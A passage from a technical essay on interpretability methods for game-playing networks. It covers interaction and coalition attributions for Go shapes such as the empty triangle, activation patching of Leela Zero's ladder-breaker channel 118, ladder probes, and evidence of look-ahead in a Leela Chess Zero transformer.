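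The researcher then chooses a few stones and leaves the rest of the board alone. If v(T) is the score when only the chosen stones in T remain, the interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, from no stones to all of them, and |S| is the number of stones in S. It takes the score with all the stones, subtracts the scores with one stone missing, adds back those with two missing, and so on. What remains is the part of the score that appears only when every stone in S is present. The formula comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963 in a paper on bargaining.

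For example, suppose White has stones on D5 (a), E4 (b) and D4 (c), which form an empty triangle. The scores are invented.

| White stones present | Score | Interaction of exactly these stones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| a | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a and b | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| a and c | 0.5 | 0 |
| b and c | 0.5 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The last interaction is 0.6 − (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5) + (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2) − 0 = −0.3. The diagonal pair gets a small bonus and the full triangle a penalty. The seven interactions add up to 0.6, the score with all three stones.

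The penalty can be stated as a rule that if White has all three stones, White's log odds are 0.3 lower than the single stones and pairs would suggest. E5 is empty in the fixed background. To include E5 in the rule, the researcher could add a black stone there as a fourth stone, d. If the penalty vanishes when d is present, I(abcd) is +0.3, which cancels the −0.3. An exception to a three-stone rule therefore appears as a four-stone interaction, and an exception to that exception needs a fifth stone.

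### Stones that duplicate each other

A negative interaction can mean that two stones are redundant rather than bad shape. For example, either of two white stones might connect a weak group to safety. Each adds 0.5 by itself, and the two together also add 0.5. The formula gives 0.5 for each stone and −0.5 for the pair, as though they harmed each other. A simpler rule is that White gains 0.5 if at least one of the stones is present.

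The researchers therefore add a second kind of interaction, for OR instead of AND:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N∖T)

where N is the full set of chosen stones and N∖T is what remains after removing T. In the example, this gives 0.5 for the pair and zero for each stone. For the empty triangle, the two readings are harder to separate, since duplicating an existing connection is much of what makes the shape bad.

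A program splits each score into a part explained by ANDs and a part explained by ORs. It starts with an even split and adjusts it for each board to make the total size of all the effects, Σ|I_and| + Σ|I_or|, as small as possible. This sum is the same kind of penalty that makes an autoencoder use few features.

The program may also change each score by up to 0.38 to absorb noise, because the alternating sum amplifies small errors. The interaction of three stones combines the errors from eight boards. If these errors are independent and typically about 0.1, the interaction has a typical error of 0.28, nearly as large as the penalty in the table. For ten stones, the typical error is 3.2.

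An allowance of 0.38 is large for a method that looks for subtle differences in shape, since it could raise White's chance of winning an even game from 50% to 59%. The researchers set it at 1% of the average size of the strongest 1% of interactions, measured before the program separated ANDs from ORs. That average must have been about 38. A score of 38 would mean that White loses about once in 30 quadrillion games, so these values reflect the calculation rather than the strength of any shape. For ten stones, the calculation adds 512 scores and subtracts another 512.

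### Correcting for unequal numbers of stones

KataGo learned mostly from boards with similar numbers of black and white stones, but removing stones often leaves one side with several extra. On average, White's score rises with White's surplus of stones but levels off when the surplus is large. This leveling off creates interactions that have nothing to do with shape. If one, two and three extra white stones were worth 1.0, 1.5 and 1.6 wherever they stood, any two would have an interaction of −0.5 and any three an interaction of 0.1.

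According to the paper, this levelling off is why most of the interactions it first extracted contained many stones. Its proof doesn't establish this, because it approximates the curve with a quadratic, and a quadratic's alternating sum is zero for any set of three or more stones. The explanation could still be right, because a curve that levels off at both ends isn't quadratic.

The researchers correct each score by subtracting a number that depends only on the surplus. This number starts as the average score for boards with that surplus, and the program then adjusts it to weaken the interactions. Large interactions became much weaker after the correction, which supports the explanation. The researchers also describe an extra penalty on interactions of six to ten stones. If they used it in this comparison, the penalty would account for some of the reduction.

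The correction also brings the scores closer to what players mean by bad shape. An empty triangle is bad mainly because White could have played elsewhere, but taking D4 off the board doesn't give White a stone anywhere else. Without the correction, an extra white stone would nearly always help White. Suppose the stone on D4 raised the uncorrected score by 0.3 when the other two were present, while an average extra stone raised it by 0.4. The corrected score would then fall by 0.1, matching the drop from 0.7 to 0.6 in the table. If every extra stone has the same average value, the correction changes only the effects of single stones and leaves the triangle's interaction at −0.3.

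### From interactions to shapes

After these steps, a position still had about 100 to 250 notable interactions, meaning at least 15% as strong as the strongest one. The researchers considered this too many to teach, so they looked for coalitions, which are groups of stones that occur together in several interactions. To measure a coalition's effect, they used a formula from Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*:

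φ(T) = Σ (|T| / |S|) (I_and(S) + I_or(S))

where the sum runs over every set S that contains the whole coalition T. A coalition of two stones gets two thirds of any three-stone interaction it belongs to. A positive result favours White.

For a single stone, the formula gives its Shapley value, a standard measure of each contributor's share of a total. The values for a, b and c are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10, which add up to 0.6. For a and b as a coalition, the formula gives 0.1 + ⅔ × (−0.3) = −0.1, although their separate values add up to 0.5. Zheng and colleagues prove that such differences always come from interactions that contain some of the coalition's stones but not all of them. Here, the difference of 0.6 is the sum of the effects of a alone and b alone.

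A coalition's attribution therefore doesn't measure the value of having those stones. The diagonal pair gives White the highest score in the table, 0.7, but its attribution is negative because it receives two thirds of the penalty for a triangle that takes one more stone to complete.

Zheng and colleagues also measure whether a group of stones acts as a unit. They add up the sizes of the interactions that contain the whole group and divide by the total for all interactions that involve any of its stones, counting only the group's proportional share of each interaction. The result for a and b is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so most of their effect comes from interactions that contain only one of them. In tests on networks trained to imitate simple formulas, the measure averaged 0.95 for groups that the formula always used together and 0.01 for groups that it never did. It would be useful for filtering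 coalitions before describing any of them as shapes.

### What the professionals recognised

The positions came from games KataGo played against itself. In each position, the researchers selected five white and five black stones and ran the network on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boards made by keeping or removing each stone. Each additional stone doubles the number of boards, so 20 stones would need about a million. After the corrections, more than 90% of the interactions in 50 positions were small. The researchers then marked 50 coalitions with guidance from professional players, who compared the attributions with their own understanding.

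Some results made sense to the players. In one game, two overlapping coalitions each had a higher attribution for White than the larger coalition that combined them. The players said this was because White already had a good local shape and one of the stones wasted a move, which is the usual criticism of an empty triangle. In another game, swapping one white stone in a coalition for another raised the attribution. The players agreed that the second stone was more valuable because it protected four others.

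Other results confused the players. One coalition of four stones had an attribution of +1.34, in White's favour, but replacing one stone changed it to −1.71. In a third game, a black stone was a low-value move according to the attributions, but the players thought it was valuable.

The surprising shapes could be discoveries, as the researchers hope, but they could also come from the attribution formula. The players treated a stone as wasteful if adding it to a coalition lowered the attribution. In the triangle, this test would wrongly mark b as wasteful. Adding b to the coalition of a and c lowers the attribution from −0.2 to −0.3, although b raises White's score from 0.5 to 0.6. The attribution falls because the larger coalition gets a larger share of the same penalty. The researchers already had the scores with and without the stone, and comparing those would be safer.

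The agreement is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the players were among the paper's authors and interpreted coalitions they had helped to choose. A stricter test would mix the extracted coalitions with random ones of the same size and ask players who didn't know which was which to pick out the meaningful ones. Zheng and colleagues partly address the selection problem in a later experiment on KataGo. They used the strongest interactions as candidates, in addition to shapes that professionals had marked, because KataGo may not divide a position into the shapes people know.

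### Does a short list of interactions explain the network?

The paper plots the scores reconstructed from all the interactions against KataGo's real scores on the 1,024 boards, and the two match closely. The algebra guarantees this match, because the interactions reproduce the score on every board exactly, apart from the allowance for noise, and would do the same for 1,024 random numbers. The only claim here that is specific to KataGo is that a few interactions are enough.

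Even that claim needs a baseline, because half of the effects can be zero whatever the scores are. Ten stones have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so there are 2,046 possible AND and OR effects but only 1,023 scores to explain, excluding the board with none of the ten stones. The program also searches for small effects. To show that the sparsity comes from training, the researchers could run the same program on an untrained network, or on KataGo's scores after shuffling them between boards.

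In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to networks that classify images. Even with a lower threshold than the Go study used, they found only about 22 notable interactions per handwritten digit and 46 per small colour photograph. The experiments differ in other ways too, but Go seems to require a longer list of interactions.

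Removing stones also creates positions that would never occur in a game. Go is better suited to this than images in one respect, because an empty point is a normal part of the game, whereas researchers have to cover part of a picture with an artificial colour. Removing stones also can't leave any group without liberties. But a strong network rarely receives a board where one side is missing half its stones in a fight, and its score there may be unreliable. One alternative would be to move a stone instead of removing it. In the example, White's third stone could go from D4 to F4, which keeps the number of stones the same and is closer to the choice a player faces. The difference in score would then compare two shapes directly, but the interactions would no longer add up to the total.

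Large interactions are unlikely to be useful in other games. In the Go paper's illustration, patterns of three stones carried over from one position to another, but a pattern of eight did not. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in image and language networks. Two networks trained on the same task shared more of their small interactions than of their large ones, and small interactions changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the input.

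To turn the triangle's −0.3 into a rule, a researcher would need to measure the same interaction in many empty triangles from different games and compare the average with that for other three-stone shapes, just as avoided moves need matched controls. If the interaction were −0.3 in nearly every position, players would have a dependable rule, but if it ranged from −1.5 to +1, they would need to know the exceptions. The published results concern individual positions, and no independent group appears to have repeated them. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of all three studies of interactions described here.

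### Testing a shape on nearly identical positions

A newer method includes a test of whether each rule holds in other positions. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) ask a language model to write motifs, short programs that return yes or no for a position. The main conditions for keeping a motif are that it is true in a larger share of winning positions than losing ones, by more than one percentage point, and that it doesn't largely repeat an earlier motif. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" held in 61.5% of winning chess positions and 5.5% of losing ones.

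To explain why one chess move is better than another, they select up to three motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one. They then test these motifs on new positions, including "nearby negatives", in which the better move was played but a later mistake lost the advantage. These can look almost the same as the good positions. One motif required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. It fitted the examples but was also true in every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

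A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three kinds of position. Motifs from Press and Golubev's method scored 29.6% on average with the best of eight language models, compared with 3.1% when they simply asked the same model for motifs. Explanations that work in other positions are evidently hard to find even in chess. The method also finds motifs in Go, but Press and Golubev say the score doesn't measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning. A motif could be good advice about shape even if the network judges positions in some other way.

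The same test would work for coalitions. If a coalition is supposed to explain White's lead, a researcher could look for a similar position where the coalition is still present but White has lost the lead through a later mistake. If the coalition's attribution hardly changes, it can't explain the difference between the two positions.

### Applying the sum to a move or a late channel

In the formula for interactions, v could be the logit of a move or the activation of a channel in one of the last blocks, instead of a score for the whole game. Either choice would link a condition about stones to the numbers in Leela Zero's final layers. Nobody appears to have tried this on a Go network.

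For the empty triangle, v could be the logit for a black move at D4 minus the logit for F4. The chosen stones would be the black ones already on D5 and E4, which gives four boards to compare. Suppose v is 0 with neither stone, −0.9 with only D5, −0.3 with only E4, and −2.4 with both. The interaction is −2.4 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0 = −1.2, so half of the network's preference for F4 when both stones are present depends on their being there together. With four boards, errors of 0.1 in v would grow only to 0.2 in the interaction. Comparing the two moves' logits also matches how players think about shape, since Black is choosing between two places for the same stone.

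A researcher can also split the calculation by channel. Because the interaction is calculated only by adding and subtracting, the interactions calculated from each channel's contribution add up to the logit's interaction, as long as the ReLU in the policy head doesn't set anything to zero. If channel 166 accounted for −0.8 of the −1.2, the researcher could record its interaction after each block to find where the penalty for the triangle first appears. She would also need to erase the missing stones from all eight board positions in Leela Zero's input, or the network would still receive them in the history. Testing other pairs of stones, such as two in a straight line, would show whether the penalty is specific to triangles.

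Cheng and colleagues have done something close to this for image and language networks. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to perform the network's task, then calculated the interactions in the classifier's log odds. Early and middle layers already contained most of the interactions that the final output used, along with many others, and the later layers mainly removed the others. If Leela Zero works similarly, a shape penalty that is still present in the last block would be a better candidate for a rule than one found only in the middle blocks.

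### Dividing a move's value between regions

In an earlier study, *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) divided the board into regions instead of individual stones. They trained student networks to predict the output of ELF OpenGo's 20-block value network from only part of the board. The students had almost the same design as that network. Four students each received a 13 by 13 corner, and nine others received overlapping 10 by 10 squares.

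Another network learned how much weight to give each student in a particular position. When a player adds a stone, the change in the full network's output is approximately

Δŷ ≈ α₁Δy₁ + α₂Δy₂ + … + αₙΔyₙ

where Δyᵢ is the change in student i's output and αᵢ is its weight. Suppose a move raises the output by 0.30, and the contributions from the four corners are 0.24, 0.05, 0.01 and 0. The first corner then accounts for 80% of the change, and the search for relevant stones can start there.

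To find those stones, Ling and colleagues took the most important region of each size and traced the student's output back through its layers to the board, focusing on activations that the new stone had changed. They did the same for the full network and added the three results to measure how strongly each existing stone is connected with the move.

Four-dan players marked the connections they considered important in the same positions. The similarity between their marks and the method's was 0.36, where 1 means identical. If this is the usual similarity measure for two distributions, about 53% of the total strength fell on the same stones. The players rated the results 3.7 out of 5 on average, between "acceptable" and "good". It is hard to know how impressive this agreement between the marks is without a baseline, since a map that highlighted the stones closest to the move might also match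 many of the players' marks.

The method gave only the strength of the connection between stones, and the players wrote the reasons themselves. In one position, they explained a strong connection between two black stones by saying that the pair split White's stones into two groups. The comparison ignored whether the stones helped or opposed each other. Connection strengths are useful for finding the part of the board that matters, but they don't give a condition that a player could apply in another game.

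The regions also limit which relationships between points a student can represent. A 13 by 13 square is just large enough to contain both D4 and the ladder breaker on Q16, but none of the four corner squares contains both. The student for D4's corner would therefore give the same output with and without the breaker. Only the network that sets the weights could respond to the breaker, because it receives all the regions.

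## Extracting rules about distant stones: the ladder

The ladder is the best-studied case in which a Go network's choice of move depends on a distant stone. Players know to continue the chase unless the fleeing side has a breaker on the path ahead. Because this rule is known, the ladder is a good test of extraction methods. A method that can't recover this rule from a network that handles ladders is unlikely to help with long-range effects that players don't yet understand.

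### Fifty pairs of positions

For *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du generated 50 pairs of positions and ran the 40-block Leela Zero network on them. Each pair contains the same ladder with and without a single-stone breaker. Black is always the attacker and always moves next. The pairs differ in where the ladder starts, where the breaker is, and how many moves of the ladder have already been played.

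Du recorded the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy head gives to continuing the ladder. It averaged −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. A breaker therefore typically makes the move about 12 times less likely, and the move's log-odds against all other moves combined fall by roughly 2.9. These figures are averages over 50 pairs, so they don't show how often the network fails to respond to the breaker.

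### Activation patching

To find out which internal numbers cause this gap, Du used activation patching. The researcher first runs the network on the board with the breaker and stores its activations. She then runs it on the board without the breaker, overwrites some of the activations with the stored ones, and lets the later blocks continue from there. If the overwritten numbers carry the information about the breaker, the ladder move should become less likely even though the board has no breaker. The effect of a patch is

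effect = (L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without)

where L is the log probability of the ladder move, and "with" and "without" refer to the breaker. A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that lowers the move as much as a real breaker does scores 100%.

Du also used a finer version, path patching. Because of the skip connections, a block's output can reach the heads directly or through any combination of later blocks. With three blocks, there are eight routes from the input to the heads, and with forty there are about a trillion. Ordinary patching affects every route through the patched block, while path patching can affect just one. To separate the routes, Du rewrote each block's output, ReLU(x + f(x)), as x + g(x), where g(x) = ReLU(x + f(x)) − x. This doesn't change what the network computes, but it makes the final channels a sum of the first convolution's output and one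 contribution from each block.

Patching has weaknesses too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of such methods, reports that researchers have questioned how faithfully they identify the important parts of a network. Du's patches also go in only one direction. They copy breaker information into a board without a breaker, which tests whether that information is enough to suppress the move. The opposite patch would test whether the network needs that information. If the network held a second copy elsewhere, the move's probability could stay low even after the patch.

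### Channel 118

Most of the effect went through one channel. Du patched channel 118 at every point of the board in blocks 0 to 4, which replaced 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, or about 0.4% of the activations in those blocks. This had an effect of 79.9%. Patching the next most important channel, 244, in the same way had an effect of 15.7%.

Applying 79.9% to the averages gives a log probability of −0.925 − 0.799 × 2.45 = −2.88, or a probability of 5.6%. The other results in the table use the same conversion.

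| Activations from the board with the breaker | Effect | Log probability | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.925 | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, blocks 0–4 | 15.7% | −1.31 | 27.0% |
| 154 sources of channel 118 | 31.5% | −1.70 | 18.3% |
| Channel 118, blocks 0–4 | 79.9% | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | −3.375 | 3.4% |

The measured size of an effect depends on the scale. Patching channel 118 accounts for 80% of the gap in log probability and 94% of the gap in percentage points.

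The calculation that produces channel 118's values is much less tidy. Du used path patching to find 154 block-and-channel combinations that matter for it, involving 89 different channels: 41 combinations in block 0, 58 in block 1, 37 in block 2 and 18 in block 3. Patching only the routes through these 154 sources recovers 31.5% of the gap, about two fifths of what channel 118 recovers. The list is too long for a person to use as a rule, and it still leaves out most of the effect.

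Channel 118 seems to record the ladder breaker, and later blocks seem to use this information only if there is a ladder to break. The channel also does not detect the ladder itself. When Du moved one of the black stones so that the ladder no longer existed, the policy changed completely, but the channel's activations looked nearly identical. Du writes at one point that the network more or less records its judgement of the ladder in this channel, which seems less accurate.

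### What the final layers contribute

Path patching also showed that blocks before block 10 have essentially no direct effect on the ladder move's score. Most of the middle blocks contribute a little directly, though blocks 17 and 24 seem to contribute nothing. The direct contributions grow towards the end of the tower.

Together with the result for channel 118, this shows fairly clearly that the final layers use information about the breaker that earlier blocks have already computed. In Du's example position, that information needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder move, and channel 118 differs drastically between the two boards by block 4. The information therefore forms almost as early as distance allows. Many later blocks then use it to lower the move's score, and the last blocks make the largest direct contributions.

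Someone who studied only blocks 35 to 39 might wrongly conclude that the network evaluates ladders there, because those blocks contribute heavily to the ladder move's score. Du found that some of these late blocks make the network less confident in the ladder move even when there is no breaker. The last-layer neurons in OthelloGPT that detected legal moves but reduced their probability had a similar effect. Du suggests that the blocks correct for overconfidence but leaves the question open.

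The later part of the calculation is spread across too many channels to list. Du patched each of the 256 channels throughout the tower and found that 13 had an effect below 0.1%, another 91 had an effect below 1%, and the other 152 had larger effects. A complete account would have to select from 40 × 256 = 10,240 combinations of block and channel. The largest such account that Du knew of, for a language model, had selected from 156 components. Du decided that the search would take too much computation and that the resulting list would mean little to anyone. The lack of a full list matters less for a rule that a player can use, because the rule needs only the condition and its effect on the move.

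### The rule and its missing half

The rule that the experiment supports is roughly this:

If a move continues a ladder and the fleeing side has a stone on the path ahead, the move's log probability is about 2.45 lower than it would be without that stone.

A player can check both conditions at the board. Channel 118 accounts for most of the second condition, but the experiment doesn't explain how the network recognises a ladder. Every position in the dataset contains one, so comparing the two boards in a pair can't isolate what the network responds to in the ladder itself. To find out, a researcher could make pairs that differ in one of the stones near the ladder's start, as Du did when moving the black stone, and patch activations between them. A full test would use four boards, one for each combination of ladder and breaker being present or absent. The breaker should lower the move's score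 only when the ladder is present.

Even the second condition may be too precise. Channel 118 could respond to stones on the ladder's path, or just to any stone of the fleeing side in that part of the board. The ladder that starts at D4 offers a way to tell these apart. A white stone on Q16, P16 or O16 breaks it. From O16, the stone helps White put one of Black's chasing stones in atari as the fleeing group passes. A stone on N16 is too far from the path, and Black captures the group. If a researcher moves the stone left from Q16 to N16, a channel that follows the path should change sharply between O16 and N16, while one that only responds to white stones in the upper right should hardly change. Du doesn't report such a test.

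The rule is also limited because Du studied only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on the same project, found that each of the other three directions seems to have its own breaker channel, also early in the network and with a large effect, though a player needs only one rule for all four directions.

The positions also used only two starting lengths, because the network's judgement was much worse for ladders that had run for fewer or more moves. Du thinks longer ladders are a problem because players rarely play ladders out, so the training games contain few of them. A faithful description of the network would need a condition on the ladder's length, which would be bad advice for a player because the human rule doesn't depend on how far a ladder has already run.

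A single stone is the simplest kind of ladder breaker. In real games, a stone beside the path may help only if another group survives, or the attacker may be able to change the ladder's direction before the ladder reaches it. Channel 118 might do nothing useful in those positions.

### Seven versions of Leela Zero

Du proposed looking at smaller and earlier versions of Leela Zero to find out when it gained the ability to judge ladders. An Australian amateur, xela, had already compared the moves of seven versions, though not their activations, in a March 2020 forum thread, *How LZ reads out ladders*. The test used two positions from a common opening. White can start a ladder at G4 in both, but the ladder works in only one. The table shows the policy head's probability for G4 before any search.

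| Version | Blocks | Ladder works | Ladder is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

The first six versions give G4 almost the same probability in both positions. The rule "Start the ladder when the nearby stones allow it" would describe all six well here. Versions 157 and 173 apply the rule more confidently, but that doesn't make it a better rule. Only the 40-block version responds to the rest of the board.

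Search corrected this mistake in the smallest networks but not in the medium-sized ones. xela allowed 2,000 playouts (search steps) per position. In the broken ladder, version 57 needed a little over 500 playouts before it preferred another move. Versions 116, 157 and 173 still chose G4 after spending over 90% of their playouts on it. Version 116 followed the ladder for several moves, evaluated the position as 79% for White, and stopped before reaching the breaker. Its policy for Black was also backwards, giving the escaping move 19% when the ladder worked and 6% when it was broken.

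Unlike Du's matched pair, these two positions also differ in the colour of several stones in the other corners, so the 40-block network might be reacting to something other than the breaker. Uberdude, another forum member, raised this problem and suggested moving the breaker one point at a time until it no longer broke the ladder, to find out whether the network responded to the change and how sharply. xela agreed to try it, but the thread ends without a result.

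In the same thread, a later version, 266, also failed. A player called ez4u let White start the working ladder, then put a black stone on its path. The program recommended a reply that left the ladder broken. After 1.3 million playouts, it had tried the black escape only three times. When ez4u played the escape on the board, White's estimated chances fell within 2,000 playouts. The policy had given the ladder-breaking move a low probability, so the network may have had little training on such positions. A KataGo network with 15 blocks, presumably helped by its ladder input, handled the position in 252 playouts.

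xela suggested that 20 blocks might not be enough to assess the whole board. Distance can't be the reason, since nine blocks are enough for information to cross it, and Du found that most of the breaker's effect in a 40-block network passes through the first five. The larger networks also came later in the project, so the improvement may be partly due to training. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train networks of different depths on the same games, or look for a channel like 118 in version 173. If it had one, the problem would lie in how the later blocks used the information.

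### A ladder head on a frozen network

Ju and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong amateurs. One used only convolutional blocks. The other, their ResTNet, had three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones. To test how much each network had learned about ladders, they added a small output network, the ladder head, which predicts whether the fleeing group can escape. They froze the rest of the network and trained only the head, so it works like a probe.

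The head was trained on about 1.66 million ladders from human games and tested on another 166,500. The dataset contains equal numbers of successful and failed escapes. The head's target was 1 for an escape and −1 for a capture. An output above 0.5 counted as a prediction of escape, one below −0.5 as a prediction of capture, and anything in between as wrong.

The head was right in 59.15% of cases on the convolutional network and 80.01% on the mixed one. Always predicting an escape would score 50%. With so many test positions, the difference between the networks can't be due to chance. But the accuracies are hard to interpret on their own, because uncertain answers count as wrong and Ju and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of error. A head that scored 59% could have been uncertain about the other 41% of the ladders or confidently wrong about them.

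They argue that the head couldn't recognise ladders unless the frozen network had learned about them. That claim is probably too strong without an untrained network as a control. Comparing the two networks is more informative, since both were trained on the same games and the head had the same task in each case.

Depth is one likely reason for the difference. The convolutional network needs nine of its ten blocks to connect opposite corners, while the mixed network can do so from its fourth block, the first that is a transformer. The mixed network also better resisted attacks based on ring-shaped groups, which fits this explanation. The result is weaker evidence about Leela Zero, which has 40 blocks and learned from its own games.

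The ladder head tests the full question of whether a ladder works, across a huge number of real positions, but it doesn't show that the policy uses the answer. Du's patching shows that channel 118 affects the move, though only in 50 simple pairs. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Its probes found information about the opponent's moves in a chess network even where patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used it, and patching can miss effects that are spread over several components. An obvious way to combine the methods would be to train a ladder head on Leela Zero and then patch the activations it relies on.

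The rule might also be found in ResTNet's attention. In one position, three black stones could escape by running towards a black stone on the left side. At the point where the escape begins, part of the second transformer block gave high weight to the three stones and to the distant one. Ju and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has captured the concept of a ladder. This is only one position, though, and attention weights alone don't show that the distant stone changed the choice of move.

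### Recognising a ladder or reading it

Du looked for signs that Leela Zero plays out ladders internally, move by move, and found a few channels whose activations resembled this. But patching showed that these channels didn't matter for the ladder move. Since the judgement forms by block 4, Du concludes that the network uses simple heuristics and doesn't search internally. This seems right for these positions, because five blocks leave little room to play out the 46-move ladder from D4 to Q16. The channels that resembled a search also show that extracting rules by looking at pictures of activations can mislead.

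It is less certain how far these heuristics generalise. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), the paper on the network that Tomlin and colleagues later probed, reports a test on 100 games with ladders from a server where an early version had played. The researchers took the decisive position from each game and added its rotations and reflections. The number of mistakes fluctuated widely during training, generally falling while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) stayed the same, rising when the researchers lowered the rate, and then falling again. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 steps per move helped but didn't remove the mistakes. A ladder rule extracted from one stage of training might therefore fit the next stage poorly.

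The researchers suspect that convolutional networks memorise specific situations because their design doesn't suit ladders. Facebook AI (2019), which developed the program, adds that the network probably needs extra training for each additional length of ladder. This fits Du's finding that the network judged ladders badly outside two starting lengths. However, one channel accounted for most of the effect across 50 pairs with different starting points and breakers, which suggests something more general than a memory of whole positions. A detector that works for common ladders and fails for unusual ones would explain both results.

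Search is a poor remedy because ladders are so long. A program that picks the correct move 95% of the time follows all 46 moves correctly only about 9% of the time. Training may also distort the policy. xela noticed that even when a network gave the first escaping move a low probability, it often ranked each later escaping move first. The suggested reason is that strong programs seldom start an escape that fails, so in their own games a player who has started one is usually right to continue. A rule like "keep running once you have started" could therefore describe the network accurately in the middle of a ladder but be disastrous advice when the ladder works.

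*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains a similar mechanism more fully than the account of ladders does. It studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. It describes channels that hold a planned path, and convolution weights that extend the path step by step until it meets an obstacle. On a board enlarged to 40 by 40 squares, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. When the researchers adjusted the weights, the plan extended farther and the network solved the level.

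A comparable account of Leela Zero would show which weights carry information about the breaker along the diagonal, and how far that information can travel before it fades. Du leaves analysing the weights behind channel 118 to future work, and notes that the rescaling and ReLUs inside each block make this hard. If the weights do pass the information along a diagonal, a researcher should be able to use them to predict which stones near the path count as breakers, and could test the prediction by moving the white stone from O16 to N16.

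## Extracting rules that depend on future moves

Some rules depend on moves that nobody has played yet, such as "sacrifice a stone here if your opponent's capture of it lets you cut over there". A ladder breaker, by contrast, is already on the board when the ladder starts. A researcher can extract a rule that depends on a later move only if the network represents that move without search.

The strongest evidence that networks represent later moves comes from chess, not Go. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests the policy of a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero transformer without search. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the one the network is choosing, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the same player's next move.

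### Positions that need look-ahead

Players can choose many good chess moves without looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions where that was unlikely. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have only one winning move, and filtered them with a much smaller and weaker network. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%, or if the large network gave any of them a probability below 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so that the line was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

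In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The filter favours sacrifices like this. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering. The results therefore describe the network in sharp tactical positions and may not carry over to quiet ones.

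Activation patching also requires a second version of each position, in which the winning move no longer works. The difference must be subtle, because an obvious one would change activations almost everywhere and patching would not locate anything. A program therefore generated a few hundred variants of each position, each with a small change, such as a removed pawn or a moved piece. The weak network served as a stand-in for simple pattern recognition. The program kept variants that lowered the large network's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's log odds for it. From these, it chose the one that altered the weak network's policy least.

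### The square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These effects averaged only 0.55, even though choosing the largest favours the comparison squares.

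The changed square matters most in the early layers, the third move's square in the middle layers, and the first move's square at the end. Part of the information passes from the third move's square to the first move's through a single attention head. Each layer has 24 heads, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that control how much information every square takes from every other. In head 12 of layer 12, Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that carries that information between the two squares. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

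That comparison depends on the puzzles with sacrifices. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than zeroing the single weight, so the head may do something else in those puzzles.

The network also has heads whose weights follow the legal moves of one kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 78 such heads for knights, bishops and rooks, out of 360. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed, except back to the square it came from. Blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles that continue beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore uses information about what a rook could do from h4, not just whether h4 is empty.

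### Reading the third move with a probe

A probe can test whether the third move is written into the activations explicitly. The one in this study gives each square y the score

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_y is the list of activations at y, h_t is the list at the square where the first move lands, and training sets the matrices U and V. The scores become probabilities in the same way as a policy head's logits. The form copies the way an attention head compares two squares.

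After layer 12, the probe identified the third move's landing square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network. A second probe of the same form predicted which square the piece comes from. The test included only puzzles that the network solves and that have one predictable line, and the probe was given the first move's landing square. Accuracy would presumably be lower in ordinary positions, where the third move depends on an uncertain reply.

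Sandmann and colleagues repeated these tests on the puzzles where the later layers drop the right move and found that the network still represents the right continuation. Patching gave the same pattern, and the probe reached 79%. In 61.6% of the puzzles, zeroing the single weight in head 12 had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The search used for training would have put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so the network wasn't simply copying a mistake in its training target.

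### Longer lines and alternatives

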